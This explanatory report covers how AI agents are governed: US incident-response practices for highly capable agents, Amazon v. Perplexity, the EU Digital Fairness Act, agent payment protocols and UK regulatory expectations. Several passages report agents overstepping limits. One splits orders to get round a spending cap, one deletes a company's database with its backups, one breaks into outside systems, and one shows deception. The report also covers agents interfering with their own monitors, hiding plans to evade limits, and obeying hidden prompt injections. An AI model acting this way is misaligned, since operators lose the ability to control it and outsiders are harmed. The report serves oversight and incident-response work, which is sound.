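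The administration had already set up another voluntary scheme in June, when Trump ordered a process for the government to examine the most advanced models before their public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the resulting rules are secret and that smaller AI companies are unhappy with the secrecy. A coalition letter that the advocacy group ARI (2026) published in September asked the White House to release the rules so that Congress could use them in writing its own. The accord, at least, is public, so journalists and employees can compare a company's behaviour with its promises.

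### The ten practices

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published much more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Its ten practices follow the five stages of managing an incident.

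| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff readiness | Give the agent only the access its task needs, and run drills |
| Detect | Monitoring; checks on the monitors | Plant a "canary", such as a file nobody has reason to open, and raise an alarm if an agent opens it |
| Respond | Evidence; shutdown | Stop the agent, pause similar ones and cancel any passwords it used |
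| Recover | Checks before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it |
| Report | Affected parties; government; the public | Tell every organisation whose systems the agent entered |

Much of this is ordinary security work. The newer advice deals with the possibility that an agent will interfere with its own supervision. Operators should keep agents from reaching the monitoring software or its logs, treat a model's output as a possible attack on the monitor reading it, and involve people in the monitoring. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch other AI systems under test, because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI alone, Johnson reports, so a company that follows their advice would have to change a common practice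 and probably spend more on staff.

Senior leaders should receive a risk assessment before a training run or test begins, and the work should start, or resume after an incident, only if they are satisfied with the level of risk. One assessment can cover several runs, so this need not slow every experiment. Because leaders approve the work, a company can identify who accepted the risk if an accident happens.

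### What counts as an incident

An "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the agent's task or to keep people in control of the agent. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one.

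"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to do what it did. The agencies treat a prompt injection as an instruction, even though it comes from someone with no right to give one. They also treat a backdoor, a hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model, as an instruction. The definition therefore covers only cases in which the agent itself departed from its task.

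A control incident is one in which an AI system is the source of the harm, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's server without being told to. A control incident can also happen without any hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

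Suppose a laboratory is testing an agent that buys office supplies. The agent may spend up to $500 per order and buy from three approved suppliers. The following three incidents are invented.

The agent has a spending limit of $500 per order, and it buys $900 worth of chairs by placing two orders of $450. Nobody told it to split the purchase, and doing so defeats the purpose of the limit, so this is a control incident if the laboratory considers $900 significant. Keeping each order under $500 doesn't excuse the agent, because the definition includes implicit policies. This is not a cybersecurity incident, because the agent used only the access it had.

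An approved supplier's website might contain hidden text telling AI agents to send their customer records to a certain address. If an agent obeys, that is an ordinary cybersecurity incident rather than a control incident, because an attacker directed the agent. The laboratory should handle it that way even if the harm is serious.

The agent writes an email to a fourth supplier to ask for a discount. The laboratory's mail server is down for maintenance, and an engineer finds the message in the queue and deletes it. This is a near-miss, because only luck kept the agent from contacting the supplier. If a filter had blocked the email as intended, it would be less clear whether this was a near-miss, because a working filter arguably removed the risk. The laboratory would still do well to record the attempt, since it shows what the agent does when it gets the chance.

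An expert at BeyondTrust, an identity security company, objects that the "uninstructed" test is hard to apply, in an article that Lebanon24 summarises. When an incident begins, investigators can usually see only the agent's identity, its permissions and a list of its actions, not why it acted. In the case of the planted instruction, the log would at first show an agent sending records to a stranger, which could be either kind of incident. The objection is fair but matters less than it seems, because in either case the laboratory first has to stop the agent, cancel its credentials and save the evidence. The classification becomes important later, when it determines what to report and how to prevent a repeat.

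### Evidence

After a normal break-in, investigators can often repeat the attacker's steps on a copy of the system. This is harder with an agent because the same model may act differently the next time, as participants in a NIST workshop observed, according to ExecutiveGov. The agencies therefore recommend that, in addition to a list of network connections, operators save the model, copies saved during its training, the test environment, and tamper-proof logs that record the time of each step, according to National Law Review's summary.

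They should also keep the actions that the controls rejected. In the split-order case, the log might show that the agent first tried to place a single $900 order and the system refused it. That would be strong evidence that the agent had hit the limit and found a way around it. Without a record of the rejected order, the two orders could look like a coincidence.

People should verify the key facts, and the operator should also check them with a model from a different family than the one under investigation, because a closely related model may share its blind spots. The amount of material is a serious obstacle, though. According to BeyondTrust's research, coding agents turned about 132,000 requests into 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or nearly ten commands per request.

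Workshop participants also raised the conflict between detailed logs and users' privacy, according to MeriTalk. National Law Review advises companies to compare the practices with their data deletion rules before an incident happens. For example, a company that promises to delete customers' conversations after 30 days needs to decide what it will do if one of them becomes evidence before then.

If an incident happens during training, the agencies add a step called "training-safe recovery". Recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor help hide it. If a developer penalises a model for writing a plan to evade a limit in its reasoning, the model may stop writing down such plans without giving them up, which would make the next incident harder to detect. Reinforcement is a concern because OpenAI's researchers attributed the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident to training that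 had rewarded it, according to Lebanon24.

### Notification and reporting

The operator should notify every party whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those it used only to reach another target. It should also give the victims' security teams timelines, so they know where in their logs to start looking, and transcripts, which may show which files the agent read.

The agencies say an operator should first meet any legal duty to report, such as reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA. They then ask it to volunteer information about control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now renamed CAISSI, and to the NSA's centre for AI security. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, as well as which computers it reached. The law might not require the laboratory to report the split order, but CAISSI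 would want to know about it.

Finally, the operator should tell the public what happened where appropriate, and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "Where appropriate" gives the operator much discretion, and a company about to sell shares, for example, might disclose few incidents.

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange for collective learning, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. Companies are more likely to discuss an embarrassing near-miss in a voluntary exchange than in a formal report, so a separate voluntary channel is useful. But a government that receives only voluntary reports can't tell whether a month without reports was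 safe.

### Who contributed

NIST had started this work before the summer's break-ins. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the government to include AI in existing incident response methods, and NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

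Computer scientists helped set the workshop's agenda. M S Raunak of NIST's information technology laboratory and Peter Cihon of its AI centre opened it with *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation on the scope of the problem. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech research group, spoke about where existing practices work and where they may break down. Nelson (2026), a NIST computer scientist, used *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* to discuss how to adapt NIST's main guide to incident response. Nelson pointed out that an AI system may be the target of an attack or may help deceive people, for example by writing better phishing emails. The control incidents in the October practices are different because the AI system itself causes them.

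Members of Task Group 8 then commented on the practices, according to ExecutiveGov. The group is part of a consortium that NIST runs with outside organisations, and it deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. MeriTalk describes it as a forum for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents. Their involvement probably made the practices more realistic, since they would have to carry them out. But ExecutiveGov mentions no similar group for organisations whose systems agents had broken into, such as Hugging Face.

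### Victims and deployed agents

Parnes argues that the practices cover affected third parties and deployed agents poorly. He is a co-founder and the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company that stands to gain if businesses feel unprotected. Still, the agencies say they wrote the practices for the organisations that run the agents, which supports part of his criticism.

The practices mostly mention victims as parties to notify, which only helps if the operator knows there is a victim. Sanger writes that companies discovered virtually all of the recent cases after the fact. The agencies recommend that operators set up a channel for reports from outsiders, so a victim could report an intrusion first, but it would need to know whose agent was involved. Agent identities that investigators can trace, as in NIST's separate identity tenets, would help with this.

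In May an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into a login problem during a routine task and deleted the company's whole database, including the backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. The deletion probably fits the definition of a control incident, since any business has an implicit policy against deleting all its data. But a company as small as PocketOS is unlikely to have canaries, a second family of models for checking facts, or a team that replays incidents. It would have gained more from a confirmation prompt and a backup that the agent couldn't reach.

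The definition also depends on the operator's rules, not on what the user wants. In the Delta case, the operator was the airline, and the user, Colleen McCarthy, apparently lost the flight she wanted to keep. However serious this was for her, the case would be a control incident only if the cancellation broke a Delta policy.

Other federal documents fill some of these gaps. On 30 April the NSA joined Australia's cybersecurity centre and others in publishing advice on adopting agents, mainly for critical infrastructure and defence, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, partners release agentic AI guidance*. A March report by NIST (2026) reviews the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release, but mostly identifies questions that need more research. David Soto, security chief of Trellix, which sells security products, told IT Brew that the government's efforts were "barely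 starting".

NIST plans to update its main incident guide and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which would fit the PocketOS and Delta cases better. MeriTalk notes that the plan has no deadlines. In the meantime, companies can use contracts to require suppliers to report incidents, allow audits and hand over evidence. The workshop's participants recommended such clauses because an agent's supplier may hold the only useful records.

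### Voluntary or binding rules

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they are quick to write and easy to change. The accord and the ten practices both appeared within three months of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, while the EU has been working on its AI Act since 2021 and has postponed much of it. The agencies expect new technical solutions to change how operators carry out the practices, and a legislature would struggle to keep up with those changes. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said on social media that the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never happen. The administration also argues that regulation would help China overtake the United States.

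Companies sometimes act against their immediate interests without a law requiring it. Sanger notes that OpenAI stopped work on GPT-6.1 Astra after the model showed high levels of deception. This is better evidence for self-regulation than the accord, because OpenAI gave something up. But outsiders can't easily learn how often a company faces the same choice and continues the work.

Those who favour binding rules point out that companies in other dangerous industries can't approve their own products. Sanger gives the examples of drug companies, which cannot approve their own drugs, and Boeing, which cannot certify its own planes. Another argument, drawn from the incidents, is that much of the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, and the accord gives it no claim against OpenAI. Competition also discourages restraint, since a company that pauses to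 fix a problem may fall behind one that doesn't. A law that applied to every company would reduce this disadvantage, which may be one reason that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have asked for government guardrails.

Voluntary rules may also gain some legal force. An article in National Law Review predicts that the ten practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and that their definitions will appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. Its main author serves on a task force of NIST's consortium and so may be inclined to think the group's work important, but courts often consider industry practice when deciding whether someone was careless.

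The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, offers another route. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists it among the bodies that are increasingly active in investigating alleged harms from AI. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and it has done so over broken privacy promises. It might therefore be able to act against a company that advertised independent audits and never arranged any, although it would be harder to punish one that hired a lenient auditor. Crowell & Moring also warns that the signatories' meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

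Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, helps to lead it. Ferguson therefore heads an agency that could investigate the AI companies while he helps to arrange their voluntary deadlines. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, an incident that a State Department spokesman described. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by 16 October the task force had adopted a charter and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". It has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

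According to Crowell & Moring, several states already require companies to report critical incidents, Illinois requires safety audits, and California has passed laws on validating AI auditors. California's approach could answer a question the accord left open, which is who is fit to be an auditor. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require risk management and outside evaluation much like the accord's, and a bill from Senator Edward Markey would create a five-member board to investigate major AI and cybersecurity incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, but it could give victims an account of events from a source other than the company responsible.

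A law could require companies to notify victims and the government when an agent enters someone else's system, but leave the reporting of near-misses voluntary and free of penalties. This would protect outsiders without discouraging companies from sharing their mistakes. The law would work only if companies noticed what their agents had done, so it would probably also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring.

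A national law also would not bind laboratories abroad. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Countries have not yet agreed to any of this, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. Sacks's doubts about international agreements have some support. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the only concrete result on AI was a plan for Chinese and American experts to start talking about safety.

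## Agents that buy and sign contracts

The American incident practices deal with agents that do things nobody told them to do. A shopping agent usually follows an instruction, so the main legal question is whether the purchase counts as the act of the customer or of the company that runs the agent. If it is the customer's act, the customer may have to pay even when the agent chose badly. If it is the company's, the company may have to cover the loss and may also need the shop's permission to use its website.

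American lawyers usually treat an order placed through a computer program as the order of the person using it. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of the rules on acting for other people, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the passage opens with "at present", which leaves room for a different rule as the technology changes.

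### Treating agents like human representatives

Kolt asks how the law's long experience with people who act for others could apply to AI agents. The article's main example is an instruction that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, proposed as a test for AI, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. A user who gives only this instruction hasn't said which platforms the agent may use, how often it should report back or whether it may pass work to other agents.

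Economists say such difficulties arise because the principal, the person who gives the instruction, can't see everything the representative knows and does. The common law, which courts in countries such as England and the United States built up case by case, imposes duties on representatives to address this. Kolt uses both economics and the common law to identify four problems. The examples below are invented.

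| Problem | Duty or rule for a human representative | Difficulty with the $1 million agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell the principal about important facts | Nobody can easily establish what the software "knows" |
| Authority | Stay within the permission given | The instruction doesn't rule out selling imitations of branded goods |
| Loyalty | Put the principal's interests first | The agent may favour a platform that pays its developer |
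| Delegation | Follow the rules on passing work to others | The agent may start ten more agents without asking |

The usual remedies also work poorly. A company can pay a salesperson a bonus, watch what they do, and sue or dismiss them. Kolt argues that financial rewards might not change how an AI agent pursues a goal, that people may be unable to follow actions that are very fast or hard to interpret, and that it's unclear how anyone would penalise software. Kolt therefore proposes three principles: agents should respect society's interests as well as their users', outsiders should be able to see more of how agents work, and the law should divide liability among the people who design, operate and use agents. Identifiers and activity logs would serve the second principle.

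The main objection comes from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes. Under agency law, a principal is generally not liable when a representative goes beyond the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. If a human representative overspends, the seller can often sue the representative instead. If the representative is an AI agent, the seller has nobody to sue. Chesterman concludes that agency law stops being useful just when an AI system becomes fast, autonomous and opaque enough to cause the hardest disputes.

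Kolt also mentions the opposing view that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as agents become more autonomous. Chesterman's point seems stronger on liability, because a duty is of little use to a victim if the party that owes it has no money. It is a weaker objection to Kolt's article, which uses agency law to analyse the problems and doesn't ask courts to apply it directly. Raji and Bashir observe that this approach relies heavily on the common law and leaves out other legal traditions, including the civil law of most EU countries.

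### Building agents that refuse illegal acts

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, start from the agent's behaviour instead of its relationship with the user. They expect agents to become able to do anything on a computer that a human expert can do, including breaking the law, and they want developers to build agents that refuse to break it. In an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, O'Keefe defined a law-following AI as one that rigorously complies with a defined set of human laws, interprets them as lawyers would, and treats them as if they applied to it as they do to a person.

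If the user with the $1 million goal told the agent to post fake customer reviews, an obedient agent would write them, but a law-following agent would refuse. The user's monitoring wouldn't prevent this harm, because the user wants the reviews posted. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply the idea of law-following agents to government in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. They think officials should verify that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before giving them power. A human official can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced officials with obedient software would lose that check.

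Laws against fake reviews apply to people and companies, not to programs. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore make agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but not the full rights of a legal person. Some scholars have gone further and proposed legal personhood.

The main objection is practical. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether law-following is technically feasible as well as whether the new legal status makes sense. A program can reliably check that an order is under $200, but whether an advertisement is misleading depends on its wording, its audience and facts the agent may be unable to check. A user could falsely claim to hold a licence to sell someone else's photographs. The agent's refusal would also depend largely on the model's training, and NIST considers guardrails of that kind insufficient by themselves.

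A commenter on O'Keefe's post *Law-Following AI 1* objected that an agent that follows human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway, so developers might do better to encode what people want directly. O'Keefe replied that making agents follow every law would be hard and unnecessary, but that most people would rather live among agents that obey the law than among agents that ignore it. Laws also have the advantage of being public and not written by the companies that build agents. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account a first step that leaves many important questions unanswered.

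One such question is what an agent should do when the law is unsettled. In 2026, a law-following agent asked to shop on Amazon for a customer would have had good reason to avoid the site in March and to return in August.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The agent in this dispute was the Assistant in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which runs on the customer's own computer. When a customer asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the site. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after Comet's release that it would not allow this. Perplexity declined to have the browser send a "user-agent string", a line of text identifying the software, that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active and block it.

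Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that the company intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon claimed the time its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet as part of its loss.

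On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (an order that applies while a case continues) against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that she found Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The appeals court suspended the order until it could decide the case.

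On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. No appeals court had settled the question before, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The decision, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), depends on the word "access", which the Supreme Court has interpreted as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person or an organisation. They treated the Assistant as a tool and asked who had used it to enter Amazon's computers.

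The judges based their answer on how the data moved. The customer's browser requested each page from Amazon and displayed it. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions but never connected to Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity had not. They took the clearest description of this arrangement from a brief by several outside groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the browser maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI.

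Older cases were of little help. Power Ventures kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and in 2016 the Ninth Circuit held it liable. But the judges assumed, without discussing the question, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. In another case, a lower court found no liability for a browser extension that copied data Facebook users had already received. The Assistant does more than that extension because it moves around the site.

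The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability, which also favoured Perplexity. Amazon's reading might have exposed customers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access, and the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted this.

Amazon reasonably countered that Perplexity's servers direct what the Assistant does on the site, whereas an ordinary browser mostly displays pages. The judges accepted that the servers might send instructions but didn't think this alone amounted to access. They left open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself would be accessing the site. An agent that runs in the cloud would test this, because the company's own computer connects to the shop. OpenAI's Dots agent can run either in the cloud or on the customer's computer, so the same product might raise different legal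 questions depending on where it runs.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and the one security risk its expert identified on a shopping site didn't involve Amazon. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy had called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and his *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) suggests that the Ninth Circuit agreed. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties groups had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*.

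The ruling is narrow. It sends the case back to the lower court, where Amazon could present new evidence, and it doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other kinds of lawsuit for the Assistant's mistakes. The Ninth Circuit added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept, as United did in November to try to keep agents out. But a shop can enforce such terms only if it can tell that an agent is at work, and the court didn't require Perplexity to identify its agent. Amazon and Perplexity still disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

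### The EU's proposed rules on shopping agents

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation on unfair commercial practices. It would replace a 2005 directive, which each member state had put into its own law, and add rules on manipulative design, advertising and digital contracts. Article 26 of the proposal covers software that can make contracts for consumers.

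William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) compares the proposal's premise with the Ninth Circuit's, because in both the agent acts for the consumer who instructs it. The proposal calls such software an "automated system". Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI, and that lawyers at the firm Bristows think it could cover simple rule-based tools. A program meets the definition even if the user approves every purchase.

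A company that offers a shopping agent would have to ask each consumer, at first use, whether the agent should ask for confirmation of every contract, only of contracts that meet criteria the consumer sets, or of none. The company would have to confirm the choice in a form the consumer can keep, and the consumer could change it at any time. Before asking for confirmation of a contract, the agent would have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity.

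Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, starts using an independent shopping agent. She chooses the middle setting and tells it to ask only about purchases over €150. Her confirmation arrives by email. When her vacuum cleaner breaks, the agent finds a €140 replacement at a shop that has no commercial relationship with the agent's provider. The agent places the order without asking her.

The agent then suggests a €20 pack of dust bags from a shop that pays the provider a commission. The price is far below her limit, but the agent must tell her about the commission and wait for her approval. William Fry explains that Article 26 requires this if the agent's provider earns money from the suggestion or has another conflict of interest involving the shop. The consumer's setting can't remove the requirement.

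| Marta's setting | €140 cleaner, no commission | €180 cleaner, no commission | €20 dust bags, commission paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every contract | Asks | Asks | Discloses the payment and asks |
| Confirm only above €150 | Buys | Asks | Discloses the payment and asks |
| Confirm nothing | Buys | Buys | Discloses the payment and asks |

This product requirement addresses Kolt's loyalty problem. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whom Dolejš quotes, regards the rules on automated systems as the most innovative part of the proposal and sees disclosure as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". The Commission's impact assessment cites Busch's research, so Busch isn't a neutral judge of how innovative the rules are. Still, the requirement goes further than a notice in the terms of service, because the consumer learns of the conflict before the purchase.

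It would also affect how providers earn money. William Fry notes that an agent funded by subscriptions could buy by itself, while one funded by commissions would have to ask the user each time. A retailer's own assistant might never be able to buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking, because the retailer always has an interest in the sale. If nearly every shop pays a commission, Marta will see so many requests that she may start approving them without reading them, a risk NIST's specialists warn about.

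The rule also depends on whether the agent's software has access to the provider's business records. A commission might come through an advertising network that pays weeks later, or a second agent might have recommended the shop in return for a fee. To comply, the provider would need to give the agent access to its commercial agreements before each proposal. To check compliance, an authority would have to compare the payments with the proposals and Marta's confirmations. Under Article 34, courts and authorities could order companies to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets.

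Article 26 doesn't settle what happens when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's page contains hidden text that leads the agent to add a €9 monthly service plan. The proposal leaves the validity and effect of contracts to national law, so Marta's position could differ between Portugal and Poland. She would keep her consumer rights, including the usual right to cancel most online purchases within 14 days. The ban on manipulative design concerns interfaces that deceive consumers, so whether it protects Marta from a page that deceived only her agent would depend on whether the agent's decision counts as hers. Article 36 would let a trader held liable for an unfair practice recover money from business partners who contributed to it, but that wouldn't by itself decide whether the service plan binds Marta.

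Shops would also remain free to refuse agents, so the Act wouldn't have forced Amazon to admit Comet.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that any breach of the new digital fairness rules would count as unfair in itself. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover in cases it investigates. According to Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), the Commission would investigate cases that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with two-thirds of the EU's population, and national authorities would handle smaller ones. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on the text, and companies would then have 12 months to comply.

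### Proving what a customer approved

The email recording Marta's choice would help her in a dispute with the agent's provider, but her bank never saw it and needs other evidence that she authorised the €140 payment. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly for authentication. The agent signs its requests, much as in Web Bot Auth, so that a shop can recognise it. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent deals mainly with authorisation, recording what the customer approved so that others can check it.

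A signed approval could work like this for Marta's vacuum cleaner.

1. Marta's phone shows the limits she is about to set, such as a vacuum cleaner for no more than €150 within a week. She confirms them with her fingerprint.
2. Her phone signs that record with a secret key that the agent never holds.
3. The agent finds the cleaner and sends the shop its order with the signed record and its own signature.
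4. The shop checks both signatures and compares the order with the limits.
5. The bank makes the same comparison before it pays, then keeps the record in case of a dispute.

An agent can't change the €150 to €500, because the signature would no longer match. If it tried to pay €180, an ordinary program could reject the payment without interpreting Marta's wishes. Mastercard's live flight booking worked on this principle.

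The evidence is weaker when the customer's approval is broader. Marta's record proves that she allowed a cleaner under €150, but not that she would have wanted this noisy model. It also can't show whether she read the screen before touching the sensor, and it would show a commission only if the provider had listed it. The record would show that she hadn't approved the €9 service plan only if it had a field for recurring payments. The people who design the format therefore decide which disputes a bank or court can settle from the record alone.

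Shops may also have to deal with several payment networks, each with its own system. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, which has an Agentic Mobile Protocol, announced that they would make their checks on agents work together. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* calls the result a "Know-Your-Agent" framework, a name that echoes banks' "know your customer" checks. The three companies plan to link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation, share standard requirements for certifying agents, and keep monitoring the agents they have certified. They modelled the framework on Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a Singaporean framework for financial agents.

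Each network would keep its own verification and make its own decisions about payments. Mastercard could therefore recognise an agent that Visa had certified and still refuse a transaction. Continuous monitoring is better than a one-time certificate because an agent's model or tools may change. But the three companies have only agreed to work towards common principles, so a small shop can't yet assume that one check will cover all three. The companies also profit when agents buy more, which gives them reason both to make certification easy and to prevent fraud.

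### What Britain's regulators expect of firms

Banks need to decide whether to accept these proofs. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), issued guidance in late 2026 that expects firms to work out how they will deal with customers' agents, according to The Paypers. The first column below lists the FCA's questions, and the other two apply them to a bank that receives a payment instruction from an agent like Marta's.

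| What a firm should be able to establish | Evidence a bank could use | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is dealing with an agent | A signature from the agent's operator | An agent that doesn't sign may look like the customer |
| What consents are in place | A record that the customer signed | Proof that the customer understood it |
| What the agent may do | Spending limits and expiry dates | Wishes too vague to turn into limits |
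| How the customer can get help | A contact and a log of the agent's steps | Logs that another company holds |

The FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A British bank could apparently reject all such payments, much as JPMorgan has blocked outside agents. Many customers might not object. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66 percent of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11 percent trusted it to place an order for them.

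When a bank uses an AI agent, the bank and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company built the agent. They have to show that they understand how autonomous the agent is, what risks it creates and how they would control it under stress. The FCA's Consumer Duty also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank that let an agent move a customer's savings would therefore struggle to defend itself by blaming the supplier, much as Air Canada failed to shift the blame to its chatbot.

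Other British regulators take a similar view. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority issued guidance that applies consumer law to agents as it does to human staff, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) warns of fines of up to 10 percent of global turnover. In a joint statement, the two regulators and their data protection and communications counterparts also asked businesses to consider how they will disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. They didn't propose a compulsory confirmation like the one in Article 26.

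The FCA's guidance also applies to technology companies. An agent that explains mortgages may need no authorisation, but one that arranges a loan or makes payments may need it, whatever its provider calls itself. A product can start to need authorisation after its launch, for example when an update gives a budgeting assistant access to a payment tool. The FCA plans to keep assessing such products as they change, and has said it will use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation. A provider would need to know which version of its agent could make payments, and from what date.

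## Who drafts the frameworks, and what computer scientists add

Computer scientists and security engineers wrote much of the guidance on AI agents. When government officials wrote it, technology companies usually advised them.

| Document | Who wrote it | Who advised or commented |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | University researchers in computing and law | Developers, who could correct their entries |
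| Model Context Protocol | Engineers, with Anthropic employees in both lead roles | Anyone who finds a sponsor and builds a prototype |
| Singapore's framework | The digital regulator, IMDA | More than 60 companies and eight public bodies |
| EU code of practice | Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs | Nearly 1,000 participants |
| NIST's identity tenets | Three NIST specialists and one from MITRE | The senders of more than 600 emails |
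| US incident practices | NIST, the NSA and CISA | A group of organisations that build and test agents |

### Why drafters need technical help

Governments often plan to regulate AI with tools that nobody has built yet. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) describe this gap in a position paper, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, and argue that technical people should help set priorities, turn policy goals into verifiable rules, and enforce those rules. Suppose a government wants AI travel assistants to spend only what their users allow. A technical adviser could point out that an airline can't see the user's limit, design a signed record that states it, and later check a company's logs to see whether its assistants stayed within it.

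Technical analysis can also identify unworkable policies before governments adopt them, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out. For example, a rule requiring websites to turn away agents without identifiers fails if websites can't tell those agents from people.

Verifiable rules are hard to write. When the European Commission reviews a technical standard for the AI Act, it checks that other testers could reproduce the standard's tests and that the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

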